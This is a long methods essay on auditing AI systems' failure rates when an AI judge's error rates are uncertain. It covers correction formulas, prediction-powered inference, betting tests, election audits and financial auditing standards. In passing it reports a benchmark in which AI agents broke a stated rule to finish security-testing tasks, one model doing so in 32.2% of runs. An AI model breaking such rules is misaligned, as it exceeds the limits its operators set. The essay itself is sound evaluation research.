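In one of their own examples, a hate-speech classifier passed even though it was wrong on 41% of posts, against a tolerance of 30%. The published figures imply that only 25 posts were labelled, and on these the judge appeared to have a t of 100% and an f of 53%. Those estimates put the lowered mark at 46%, and the classifier passed because the judge flagged only 44.7% of posts. A test using the labels alone would have failed it. The corrected failure rate works out to −17%, which is impossible and could have alerted the auditor to the problem.

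The test did much better over many repetitions. The main simulation used 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a tolerance of 25%. The researchers also tested small classifiers on two collections of toxic and hateful posts, Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, and the language model Alpaca-7B on SafeRLHF, a collection of prompts and answers with safety labels. Wrong passes stayed close to the 5% limit, and with accurate judges the test passed sound systems considerably more often than direct testing did.

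### When the judge is worth using

With large samples, the test has more power than direct testing on the same human labels only if

J² > [ α²t(1 − t)/θ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/(1 − θ) ] / [ θ(1 − θ) ]

The judge in the example does not meet this condition for a chatbot that fails 3% of the time, since the left side is 0.46 and the right side is 1.23. A judge with a t of 95% and an f of 1% does. The table gives the approximate chance that this chatbot passes at a 5% tolerance, with 300 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts:

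| Test | Judge with t = 70%, f = 2% | Judge with t = 95%, f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 45% | 45% |
| "Noisy but Valid" | 35% | 86% |
| Same test, t and f known exactly | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The auditor would do better to ignore the weaker judge's verdicts. The condition depends on θ, which the auditor does not know, but a guess is enough to choose between the two tests in advance. A bad guess reduces power but does not make a wrong pass more likely.

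The auditor should use separate sets of labels to choose the judge and to measure its error rates, as Feng and colleagues recommend. If an auditor tries five judges on 300 outputs and keeps the one with the best t and f, those figures will be partly due to luck and will overstate the judge's accuracy. An auditor who can't afford a separate set can instead set a stricter limit on the risk of a wrong pass, such as 1% for each of the five judges.

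### Treating outside figures as known

Feng and colleagues call the difference in power between their test and one with exact knowledge of t and f the "Oracle Gap", and prove that their test can't close it without more labels. Borrowed figures are tempting because they seem to close it without any labelling. If an auditor puts a vendor's t and f into the formula as if they were exact, the last two terms under the square root disappear, and the test appears to have the power in the last row of the table, which assumes infinitely many labels.

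With the borrowed figures from the earlier example, the lowered mark is 9.0% instead of 4.0%, so the chatbot passes. Using the vendor's sample sizes for m₁ and m₀ would help only a little, because those terms account for chance variation in the vendor's test but not for any difference between the vendor's cases and the auditor's.

A milder version of this shortcut restricts t and f to a range. Feng and colleagues found that ranges within 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the true values increased power, especially with fewer than 50 labels. But they built those ranges from the true values, which an auditor does not have. They also warn that ranges excluding the true values can increase wrong passes.

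### Intervals, and which cases to label

Lee and colleagues use the same ingredients to put an interval around the corrected failure rate. In the notation used here, its half-width is approximately

1.96 × √[ q(1 − q)/n + θ²t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀ ] / J

They also add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each group of labelled cases before calculating. For a judge with no false alarms on 276 acceptable outputs, this changes the estimate of f from exactly zero, with no uncertainty, to 1 in 278. In simulations with 200 labels and 1,000 judged cases, the 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained it, except near the few values where the judge's two kinds of error cancel.

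The interval is shortest when the labels include the right mix of failures and acceptable outputs. For an accurate judge, Lee and colleagues show that the best ratio of labelled failures to labelled acceptable outputs is about

q/(1 − q) × √[ (1 − t)/f ]

For the example chatbot, the ratio of failures to acceptable outputs comes to 0.31, or about 71 failures and 229 acceptable outputs in 300 labels. A random sample of the same size would contain 24 failures. Using the better mix instead of a random sample would cut the standard error of the failure rate from about 1.6 to 1.5 percentage points.

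Finding 71 failures is difficult. At a failure rate of 8%, reviewers would have to read nearly 900 random outputs, and those labels alone would estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 0.9 points. Taking the extra failures from outputs the judge flagged would bias t upwards, and taking them from another system would make t an external estimate again. The allocation therefore saves money mainly when the auditor already has a representative set of known failures.

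Lee and colleagues also ask when a corrected judge outperforms the same number of human labels. According to their large-sample formula, a judge that is equally accurate on failures and acceptable outputs cannot do this at any failure rate unless it is right more than 85% of the time. It must be right about 94% of the time if the failure rate is 8%, and 97% if it is 3%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

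### Correcting the judge's average

Prediction-powered inference uses the labels more efficiently. The auditor measures the difference between the judge's flag rate and the reviewers' failure rate on the labelled outputs, then corrects the judge's flag rate on the large sample by that difference, without estimating t and f. In the example, the judge flags 23 of the 300 labelled outputs and reviewers find 24 failures, so the judge's flag rate is 0.33 percentage points too low. Adding this to the flag rate of 7.44% on the large sample gives an estimate of 7.8%.

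Prediction-powered inference does not require the judge to be equally reliable on every kind of output. If the judge often flags harmless questions about overdoses and rarely flags harmless recipes, a random sample will include both in roughly the proportions in which they occur, so the average error will reflect that mix. The Rogan–Gladen correction also accounts for the mix when t and f come from such a sample, but prediction-powered inference does not divide by J, so a weak judge does not magnify the sampling error.

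A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the judge:

estimate = failure rate in the labelled sample + λ × (flag rate in the large sample − flag rate in the labelled sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 the judge has no influence. The auditor chooses λ to minimise the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight. For the example data, the methods compare as follows:

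| Method | Estimated failure rate | Standard error | Human labels that would do as well alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 8.0% | 1.57 points | 300 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 7.7% | 1.62 points | 280 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 7.8% | 1.23 points | 490 |
| PPI++ | 7.8% | 1.13 points | 570 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worst because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates and does not use the direct evidence that 24 of 300 random outputs were failures. The "Noisy but Valid" test has the same weakness, and in Feng and colleagues' experiments the prediction-powered methods usually had more power than this test, particularly with poor judges. Feng and colleagues accept the lower power because an auditor can use estimates of t and f to see what is wrong with a judge.

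Chen and colleagues prove that this ranking holds in general for yes-or-no labels. In large samples, the original prediction-powered method has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance, and PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest possible variance. In their simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the original method's. With a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

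They also used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict which of two chatbots people preferred on Chatbot Arena. With human labels for a tenth of the comparisons (41 to 49 labels), the 90% intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. By the ordinary formula, that many labels alone give an interval about 0.25 wide, so these judges, whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have added little or no precision.

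Prediction-powered inference is stricter than Rogan–Gladen in one respect: the labelled sample must contain the same share of failures as the system under audit, apart from chance. Suppose an auditor labels a set in which half the outputs are failures. The example judge, with its true t of 70% and f of 2%, misses 30% of the failures and wrongly flags 2% of the other outputs, so the failure rate it reports for this set is 14 points too low. Adding 14 points to the 7.44% it reports for the audited system gives a failure rate of 21%, when the truth is 8%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason, since it would still give 8%. But if the auditor labels a fresh random sample from the audited system, the shares match and prediction-powered inference is the better choice because it is more efficient.

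Auditors may also label some kinds of output more often than others, as long as they know the chance of selecting each output and weight the labels accordingly. But *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of these methods assume a selection plan that does not depend on earlier labels. An auditor who changes the plan as results arrive, or stops when the results look good, needs a method that accounts for those decisions.

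### Labelling what the judge let through

Labeling only the outputs that the judge flagged measures the judge's precision but not how many failures it misses. Auditors with few labels may still do this because most of the visible failures are among those outputs. Suppose a chatbot fails 6% of the time and the judge catches 70% of the failures. If reviewers read every flagged output and make no mistakes, they will confirm failures in only 4.2% of all outputs, and the chatbot will pass at a 5% tolerance.

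Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, measured this problem on 35,618 LinkedIn job postings. A 7-billion-parameter language model read each posting and decided whether the job was remote. About 95% of the postings it flagged as remote were remote according to their text, so an audit that checked only flagged postings would have approved the model. But the model missed 55% of the postings that employers had marked as remote. It flagged only 6.9% of all postings, while employers had marked 13.4%.

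Farahat used these labels to compare pay for remote and on-site jobs. Remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than similar on-site jobs when classified by the model's labels, and about 16% more when classified by the employers' markings. Removing the model's false positives made the estimate slightly worse, while removing its misses brought it almost exactly to the employers' figure. About two thirds of the error arose because the missed jobs were better paid than those the model caught. That source of error would not affect a simple failure rate, which counts every missed failure the same, but it would matter if an auditor weighted failures by severity and the judge missed the worst ones.

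Finding misses takes many labels because they are rare among the outputs the judge passes. In the main example, the judge passes 9,256 of 10,000 outputs, and only 240 of those, or 2.6%, are failures. Farahat divides the labels using a rule Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, which samples each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the spread of errors within it. For estimating the chatbot's failure rate, the rule assigns about 54 of 300 labels to flagged outputs and 246 to the rest. After weighting, the standard error is about 1.05 percentage points. Purely random sampling would need roughly 660 labels to match that.

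The auditor needs a pilot sample to estimate the spread in each group. If the pilot finds no misses among the outputs that the judge let through, the formula would assign no further labels to them, so Farahat replaces the zero with the upper limit of 3/n. The largest group in the LinkedIn data held about 28,500 postings that the model had not flagged and that contained no keyword for remote work. Readers checked 336 of them and found no remote jobs, which puts the share of missed remote jobs below 0.9%. The group could still contain about 250 of them, more than a tenth of the number of postings the model flagged.

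### The price of labels

If an expert needs five minutes for each output, 300 labels take 25 hours. That is a modest amount of work for one audit of an important system, but a developer with many versions, languages and types of harm would need to repeat the labeling for each combination it wanted to certify separately.

An auditor needs many more labels when the tolerance is stricter. To have an 80% chance of passing a system whose true failure rate is half the tolerance, an auditor needs about 2,000 labels at a tolerance of 1% and about 20,000 at 0.1%. Fewer labels are needed if the system's failure rate is far below the tolerance. For example, at a tolerance of 5%, a system that fails 0.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of passing the financial auditors' test, which requires 60 items with no failures.

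A more accurate judge reduces the number of human labels an audit needs, but some are still required. Farahat improved the LinkedIn labels by also treating a job as remote if its location was only "United States", which raised the share of remote jobs identified from 45% to 72%. Estimating the pay gap among remote jobs to a given precision then took about 1,500 human labels instead of 2,100 to 3,000. Having the model label more postings would not have reduced either number, because the remaining uncertainty came from the human sample.

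*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* suggests that an auditor may accept the judge's verdicts without paying for expert labels when the stakes are low and the thing being measured is well defined. It does not extend this to safety assessment, where researchers still use expert ratings as the standard for assessing judges.

### Errors in the reference labels

Every method in this section assumes the human labels are correct. If reviewers miss 40% of failures and never reject an acceptable output, a chatbot that fails 8% of the time appears to fail 4.8% of the time, and a large enough audit will pass it at a 5% tolerance. Adding a judge does not help, because the corrections move the judge's average towards the reviewers' average. Feng and colleagues list noisy human labels as an unsolved problem when their test is used on subjective questions such as safety.

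In Farahat's audit, a person and the language model Claude coded each job posting independently, and they agreed on 67% to 73% of postings before settling their differences. Most disagreements were about the definition, such as whether a hybrid job counts as remote. A written rule settled those, and an auditor can write such a rule before labelling starts.

Existing records can be wrong too. Of the postings that the model flagged as remote but employers had not marked as remote, 86% were remote according to the text of the posting. An auditor who trusted the employers' markings would have counted those correct flags as model errors.

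Some reference labels come from a model instead of a person. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of 54 sets of code, and a model calibrated to those experts labelled the other 39. The paper describes this as a weakness. If the judge and the labelling model miss the same failures, their labels will match on those failures, and the measured t will be too high.

Reviewers should also work without seeing the judge's verdict, which could sway them. Farahat hid both the model's label and the salary from the readers. The person had first read 200 postings with the salary visible, and in that reading their decisions varied with pay about three times as steeply as in the blind reading. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but hiding information has little downside if the auditor does it carefully. Farahat's first attempt deleted every sentence that mentioned pay,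 and in 6% to 12% of postings this also removed the words that showed whether the job was remote.

When reviewers can't decide some cases, the auditor can calculate a range for the number of failures, as with the unconfirmed gunshot alerts. If the chatbot's 300 labels include 6 clear failures and 5 unresolved cases, it has between 6 and 11 failures. The limit is 8, so a cautious auditor would not pass it until further review found at least three of the five acceptable.

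### Whose outputs, and when

The labels support conclusions only about the set of outputs the auditor sampled from. To audit a deployed chatbot, the auditor therefore needs a random sample of its logs from a stated period, produced with the version and safety filters that users had. If the developer picks the conversations, or leaves out a language or a group of customers, the formulas still produce an interval, but it doesn't apply to the chatbot as deployed. Reusing labels from the previous version causes the same problems that reused calibration caused in the tests of coding agents.

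Repeating a measurement can be harder than making it once. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to compare language models on European executives' decisions, warns that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. It adds that the original experts are unlikely to have time to evaluate new models as they appear. An auditor who plans to compare versions can keep a sample of the old outputs and have the new reviewers relabel some of them. If the new reviewers find more failures in those outputs than the original reviewers did, part of any apparent decline in the new version's quality comes from stricter reviewing.

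## Can outside figures be used without the verdict depending on them?

An auditor can use an outside figure without the verdict depending on it if the figure is used only to plan the testing. If the calculation needs the figure, the auditor can check how much the verdict depends on it, replace it with a range, or combine it with local labels. These measures protect the verdict less than keeping the figure out of the calculation, but they need few or no new labels.

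### How wrong the figure would have to be

A tipping-point analysis asks how far a figure would have to be from the truth to change the verdict. In the main example, the judge flags 7.44% of outputs. The auditor borrows a t of 95% and an f of 5%, estimates a failure rate of 2.7% and passes the chatbot at a 5% tolerance. The estimate equals the tolerance α exactly when

αt + (1 − α)f = q

With t at 95%, the system fails if f is below about 2.8%. With f at 5%, it fails if t is below about 54%. Allowing for sampling error in 10,000 verdicts raises these thresholds to 3.3% and 63%.

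The pass looks safe against errors in t, since it would be overturned only if a judge that supposedly catches 95% of failures actually missed nearly half of them. But a drop in f of about two percentage points would be enough to overturn it, and in Shire and Kim's tests of filter probes, f changed by much more than that after a single model update.

Varying one rate at a time makes a pass look safer than it is, because both borrowed rates may be too high. The lowest f that keeps the estimate under 5% rises as t falls:

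| True positive rate t | Lowest f at which the chatbot passes |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 3.6% |
| 70% | 4.1% |
| 60% | 4.7% |

The analysis also shows the auditor what to measure. Among the 300 labelled outputs in the previous section, the judge flagged 6 of the 276 acceptable ones, which gives an estimate of 2.2% for f. The sample is too small to estimate f precisely, but it removes the basis for the pass.

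Some benchmarks vary the assumed judge error in a similar way. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 language models with attack prompts written for ten countries. GPT-5.2 judged which attacks succeeded, and it agreed with human annotators on 82.9% of 700 sampled responses. The researchers then ran 1,000 simulations, randomly flipping GPT-5.2's labels at rates based on the observed disagreement. They also tried higher rates, including doubled rates for five countries outside the original validation set. The model rankings barely changed, with average rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.98.

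Choi and colleagues acknowledge that simulating random errors does not rule out systematic bias. If the judge's error rates are the same for every model, each model's reported rate is q = f + (t − f)θ, where θ is the true success rate, t is the share of successful attacks the judge catches, and f is the share of failed attacks it counts as successes. The models then keep their order, apart from sampling noise. Suppose attacks truly succeed 40% of the time against model A and 45% against model B. A judge with a t of 80% and an f of 10% reports 38% for A and 41.5% for B, which preserves the order. If the same judge catches only 65% of the successes against B, it reports 34.8% for B, and the order reverses. Simulating random errors at equal rates would not reveal this reversal.

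A stable ranking is also little help in deciding whether one model passes. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the benchmark's lowest attack success rate among the leading models, at 2.8%. If the judge missed half of all successes against every model and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 5.6%. The ranking would stay the same, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet would fail at a 5% tolerance.

The values an auditor tries also have to be realistic. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents security-testing tasks that they could complete only by breaking a stated rule, such as a ban on entering a client's internal systems. An AI judge looked for other violations in the runs where the agent had not completed the task. The researchers published the results with and without a correction for the judge's errors, and treated the corrected results as a sensitivity analysis.

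The judge's f was 34.6% on the calibration set, mostly because it flagged runs that the human annotators disagreed about. When an expert checked a fresh sample of the benchmark's own runs, f was 9.5%. Caldwell and colleagues used the 9.5% figure, which raised the estimated share of runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 kept to the rules from 70.0% to 77.4%. With the 34.6% figure, the corrected violation rate among the judged runs would have been negative for six of the eight models.

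### Replacing the figure with a range

An auditor who doesn't trust a single value can calculate the failure rate for every plausible pair of t and f. Suppose t is between 60% and 95% and f is between 1% and 5%. The estimate falls as either rate rises, so the extremes are at opposite corners:

- With t = 95% and f = 5%, the failure rate is 2.7%.
- With t = 60% and f = 1%, it is 10.9%.

Allowing for sampling error widens the range to about 2.1% to 11.8%. The tolerance falls within that range, so an auditor with only this information should call the result inconclusive.

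The auditor can work out in advance which flag rates would lead to a pass or a fail. With these ranges, and before allowing for sampling error, a flag rate below 3.95% is a pass, a rate above 9.5% is a fail, and anything in between is inconclusive. The judge in the example has a true t of 70% and f of 2%, so a chatbot would pass the audit only if its failure rate were below about 2.9%, and would fail the audit only if that rate were above 11%.

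Narrowing the range for f helps most. If the auditor learned that f was at most 2.5%, the lowest possible estimate would be 5.3%, and the chatbot would fail, ignoring sampling error. If the auditor instead learned the exact value of t, the estimate could still fall anywhere from 3.8% to 9.3%, and the audit would remain inconclusive.

An auditor can sometimes reach a verdict with a limit on only t or f. Since t cannot exceed 100%, the failure rate is at least (q − f)/(1 − f), so an upper limit on f can justify a fail even if the auditor knows nothing about t. If f is at most 2%, for example, the chatbot's failure rate is at least 5.6%. Similarly, since f cannot be below zero, the failure rate is at most q/t, so a lower limit on t can justify a pass. If t is at least 60%, any chatbot with a flag rate clearly below 3% passes.

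These verdicts are reliable only if the limits are. Limits set at the lowest and highest values in published studies may not cover a new system. In Jiapeng Li's study of coding agents, one judge accepted anywhere from 7.5% to 95% of failed patches, depending on the agent. Ranges wide enough to cover such differences will leave many audits inconclusive.

Auditors can also design a task so that some failures can be identified without a judge. In ScopeBench, an agent could obtain the secret code that completed a task only by breaking the rule, so submitting the code proved a violation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 submitted it in 32.2% of its restricted runs. An auditor who tolerates violations in at most 10% of runs could fail the model without knowing the judge's error rates, but could not pass a model just because it rarely submitted the code.

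### Combining outside limits with local labels

An auditor who has some human labels can use an outside range alongside them. The constrained maximum likelihood method of Shen and colleagues uses six counts. Four come from the labelled outputs, one for each combination of human label and judge verdict. The other two are the numbers of flags and passes among outputs that only the judge graded. The method finds the values of θ, t and f that make these counts most probable, while keeping t and f within chosen limits.

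In the experiments, the limits were 75% credible intervals calculated from the human labels. On collections of toxic comments and of unsafe chatbot answers, using these limits reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9% compared with the best methods that used no limits. An auditor could get roughly the same improvement from 10% more labels. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates t and f separately in each group reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

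These gains do not show what a vendor's figure would add, because the limits were set without outside figures. They are also gains in average accuracy, whereas an audit needs to limit how often it passes unsafe systems. The method reduces random variation but can introduce some bias, and a bias towards low failure rates can lead an audit to pass an unsafe system even if the average error falls.

The danger is clearest when the auditor sets each error rate to a single value instead of a range. Shen and colleagues prove that a wrong value leaves a bias that does not disappear as the data grow. Suppose the auditor of the example chatbot has 300 reviewer labels, of which 24 (8%) are failures, and 10,000 further judge verdicts. If the auditor fixes t at 95% and f at 5%, the method estimates a failure rate of 3.1%, compared with 2.7% without any labels. The chatbot still passes because the 10,000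 verdicts, interpreted with the wrong error rates, outweigh the reviewers' labels.

Looser limits give the labels more influence. If the auditor allows t to be anywhere from 85% to 100% and f anywhere from 3% to 7%, the estimate rises to 5.6%. Both ranges still exclude the true values and the estimate is still too low, but the chatbot no longer passes.

Slightly wrong outside values can still help when there are few human labels, because they reduce random variation by more than they add in bias. By the paper's approximation, with the example judge and about 33 judge verdicts for every human label, fixing f one percentage point too high lowers the mean squared error only when there are fewer than about 210 human labels. If the error is half a point, the limit is about 840. As with the Rogan–Gladen correction, errors in f are most harmful when failures are rare.

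A Bayesian prior is a softer constraint because enough local evidence can outweigh it. The auditor could treat the borrowed f of 5% as if it came from 100 acceptable outputs with 5 false alarms. Adding the 6 false alarms in 276 local cases gives 11 in 376, or 2.9%. But if the vendor tested 10,000 outputs and the auditor counts them all, the combined figure is 4.9%, and the local labels barely affect it. The auditor should therefore weight the vendor's figure by how closely the vendor's cases resemble the local ones, which can't be judged from the size of the vendor's study.

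### Betting on each label

A betting test removes the outside figure from the verdict altogether. The auditor labels random outputs one at a time and keeps a score that starts at 1. After each label, the auditor multiplies the score by

1 + λ(α − x)

where α is the tolerance and x is 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable output. The stake λ can be anything from 0 to 1/(1 − α), which keeps the score from going below zero. Acceptable outputs raise the score and failures lower it. The system passes if the score reaches 20.

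The chance of a wrong pass is at most 5%, whatever stake λ the auditor chooses. If the true failure rate θ is at or above the tolerance α, the average multiplier is 1 + λ(α − θ), which is at most 1, so the average score never rises above its starting value of 1. Let p be the chance that the score ever reaches 20, and suppose the auditor stops as soon as it does. Audits that reach 20 contribute at least 20p to the average score, and the rest contribute at least zero. So 20p is at most 1, and p is at most 5%.

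This is an instance of Ville's inequality. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) cites Jean Ville's 1939 thesis. The argument still holds if the auditor checks the score after every label, stops at any time, or changes λ along the way, as long as each stake is fixed before the next label is known.

An outside estimate of the failure rate can help the auditor choose the stake. If the auditor expects a failure rate of θ, the stake that makes the score grow fastest is

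λ = (α − θ) / (α(1 − α))

With this stake, an acceptable output multiplies the score by (1 − θ)/(1 − α) and a failure multiplies it by θ/α. Each factor is a likelihood ratio, the probability of that result at the expected rate divided by its probability at the tolerance. Abraham Wald used such ratios in the sequential test he published in 1945.

An auditor who relied on a vendor's claim that its system never fails would choose the highest permitted stake, about 1.053 at a 5% tolerance. The system would then pass after 59 acceptable outputs in a row, but a single failure would permanently reduce the score to zero. With a stake of 1, the system needs 62 acceptable outputs in a row to pass, as in the missing-mass example, but the score can recover from a failure.

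The table shows roughly how many labels a sound system needs on average to pass at a 5% tolerance, depending on the guess used to set the stake:

| True failure rate | Guess of 1% | Guess of 2% | Guess of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120 | 140 | 190 |
| 2% | 360 | 250 | 290 |
| 3% | Usually never passes | 1,100 | 610 |

With an optimistic guess of 1%, the score tends to shrink once the true rate is above about 2.5%, so a system above that rate will usually not pass even if it meets the standard. But an optimistic guess does not help an unsafe system. The example chatbot, which fails 8% of the time, has at most about a 0.3% chance of passing with the same guess.

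The auditor can also hedge by splitting the initial score equally among the three guesses and adding up the resulting scores. The combined score is still a fair bet, so the limit on wrong passes is unchanged. A system with a true failure rate of 3% would then pass after an average of at most about 840 labels. If the auditor had relied on the 1% guess alone, the system would usually never pass.

Neither the betting test nor direct testing with human labels uses t or f, and both rest on the same assumptions. The betting test also needs far more human work than taking those two numbers from a benchmark.

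### Risk-limiting election audits

Election auditors have used this approach for years, with the reported vote totals as the outside figure. In *ClipAudit*, Rivest (2017) explains that if the reported winner is wrong, a risk-limiting audit must have a large, pre-set chance of examining every paper ballot and so correcting the result. Officials draw ballots at random and stop early only if the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough.

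BRAVO, a widely used method, uses the reported vote shares to set its bet. Suppose the reported shares are 60% for candidate A and 40% for candidate B. Each ballot for A multiplies the score by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each ballot for B multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. With a risk limit of 10%, the audit stops when the score reaches 10. In Rivest's example of an election with 50,000 ballots, the audit needs 119 ballots on average if the reported shares are right.

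If the reported result is instead 70% to 30% while the true result is still 60% to 40%, the multipliers become 1.4 and 0.6. The score then tends to shrink even though A won, and the audit will probably examine all 50,000 ballots. The mistake in the reported totals adds a great deal of work, but it does not make the audit more likely to confirm a wrong winner.

Later methods reduce that drawback. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) describes one bet based on the reported vote totals and others that spread the money over many possible margins and don't need those totals. In the paper's simulations, small errors in the totals made little difference to the bet that relied on them, but larger errors could make the audit much longer.

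Philip Stark's ALPHA method can start with a guess at the vote shares based on the reported results, then update it using the ballots officials have already examined. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) notes that a more accurate guess means officials need to examine fewer ballots. In *ALPHA*, Stark found that when the reported shares are wrong but the reported winner is right, his method needs smaller samples than BRAVO, by a factor of about 100,000 in some examples.

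If the evidence in an election audit stays weak, officials can count every ballot and learn who won. But nobody can label all the outputs that a chatbot will produce next year, so an AI audit whose score never reaches 20 has to end without a pass.

### Betting tests for AI

The same bets can produce an estimate of the failure rate as well as a verdict. The auditor bets separately against every possible rate and discards a rate when the bet against it scores too high. The remaining rates form an interval, and repeating this after every label gives a confidence sequence. With 95% probability, all the intervals in the sequence contain the true rate, however often the auditor checks.

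*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* applies confidence sequences to 33,403 species labels on wildlife records from Kenya. Such labels can determine conservation payments. Errors in the submitted labels had raised the area's biodiversity score from 4.94 to 8.16. The paper's method typically needed 603 expert checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points with about 95% confidence, while an earlier confidence sequence needed 4,021.

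The method needs fewer expert checks because it predicts which labels are wrong. Before each check, it predicts the error rate in each group of records and chooses a group at random, favouring those where it is least certain. An expert then checks one record from that group. The method takes the difference between the expert's finding and the prediction, weights it to allow for the uneven chances of selection, and adds it to the overall estimate. If a prediction is wrong, the corrections vary more and the interval shrinks more slowly, but the estimate is still right on average. The study's predictions came from earlier checks, but an auditor could use an outside classifier's predictions in the same way.

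An auditor may also want to find a group of cases on which a system does badly. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) reverse the bet, so that the score rises with each failure and a high score means the system fails the audit. The auditor can choose which group to test next based on earlier results. The researchers tried this on a language model that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category.

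An outside tip about where a system is weak can greatly reduce the number of labels an auditor needs. If the required accuracy is 83%, an auditor who tests only a category with 58% accuracy, and bets on that figure, would need roughly 20 cases to show that the system falls short. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, an auditor who knew the weak group in advance typically needed 15 to 25 cases. Even if the tip is wrong, the risk of failing a sound system stays within the chosen limit.

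A pass here, however, means only that this search did not find a weak group. In the same simulations, auditors with fixed, inefficient search plans often passed systems that had such a group. A misleading tip could cause the same error by sending the auditor to the wrong cases. The betting test for an overall failure rate avoids this problem because it uses a random sample of all outputs.

Similar protection is possible for systems already in use. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) study how to choose which AI decisions an expert should review. Each decision has a confidence score, which may come from a different model. The simplest version of their method sends every decision that scores below a threshold to the expert and spot-checks a random share of the rest. If a spot check finds an error, the threshold rises sharply, so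 the expert reviews more decisions. If the expert finds an error in a decision below the threshold, the threshold falls slightly.

This keeps the share of errors that escape review close to a chosen target, however poor the confidence scores are. A bad score only makes the expert review more decisions than necessary. The method needs no assumptions about how errors arise, but its guarantee is weak when they are rare. The gap between the actual share and the target is at most

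(1/η + 1/γ) / N

where η sets how far the threshold moves after each error, γ is the spot-check rate and N is the expected number of errors. If η is 0.1 and γ is 10%, the gap is at most 2 percentage points when the system makes 1,000 errors, but it could be 20 points when it makes 100. Gibbs and colleagues therefore propose a different measure of error for systems that seldom fail.

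## What do auditing rules and AI laws let auditors take from others?

Financial auditing standards let auditors use other people's figures but make the auditors responsible for judging whether those figures are good enough. AI laws more often require someone to publish a figure or explain where it came from, which protects an audit less.

### Outside evidence in financial audits

Financial auditors regularly rely on numbers they did not produce, such as share prices, unemployment forecasts and mortality tables. The main international standard on such evidence is ISA 500, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Under the British version, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)*, auditors must consider the relevance and reliability of all the information they use as evidence, including information from outside. (The FRC, or Financial Reporting Council,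 regulates auditors in the UK.) Further duties depend on who produced the information:

- If the company under audit produced it, the auditor evaluates whether it is reliable, precise and detailed enough for the audit's purpose, and tests its accuracy and completeness where necessary.
- If an expert produced it for the company's management, the auditor evaluates the expert's competence and objectivity, and whether the work is appropriate evidence for the point at issue.
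- If it comes from an "external information source", which supplies information suitable for a broad range of users, only the general duty applies.

The standard covers financial statements, but its categories fit AI audits well. An audited developer's own error rates for its safety filter belong in the first category. A laboratory the developer hires to test the filter on this product is an expert, and a public benchmark of AI judges is an external information source. The same organisation can be in different categories for different figures. An actuarial body is an external information source when it publishes a mortality table for general use, but an expert when it calculates one company's pension obligations. A benchmark's error rates can be wrong for one chatbot, just as an accurate general mortality table can be wrong about how long one company's pensioners will live.

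According to the FRC's guidance, gathering more evidence may not make up for its poor quality. In the main chatbot example, judging more outputs only made a wrong pass more likely. Under the same guidance, auditors may reuse evidence from an earlier audit only after determining whether anything has changed that affects its relevance. If two sources conflict, the auditor must decide what further work would resolve the conflict, so an auditor whose own labels contradict a borrowed f could not simply keep using it.

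The IAASB is revising these rules. It issued a draft of a new ISA 500 in August 2026 and is taking comments until December 15 (IAASB, *Latest On Our Projects*, 2026). It aims to finish in the last quarter of 2027 (IAASB, *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026). The draft includes a new definition of audit evidence for "today's digital environment" (IAASB, *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response*). The board is also writing guides on how audit firms should evaluate AI tools before their staff use them on an audit, and it plans to approve the full set by June 2027.

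### Judged risks in the audit risk model

Audit risk is the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to readers. Auditors commonly break it down as

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it. The auditor judges the first two and plans enough testing to bring the product of all three down to an acceptable level.

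Suppose the target audit risk is 5% and the auditor judges inherent risk and control risk to be 50% each. Detection risk can then be as high as 20%, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 is 5%. If a material error would affect 5% of items, and the auditor accepts the accounts only when a sample contains no errors, 32 items are enough (0.95³² is 19%). An auditor who set both inherent risk and control risk at 100% would need 59 items.

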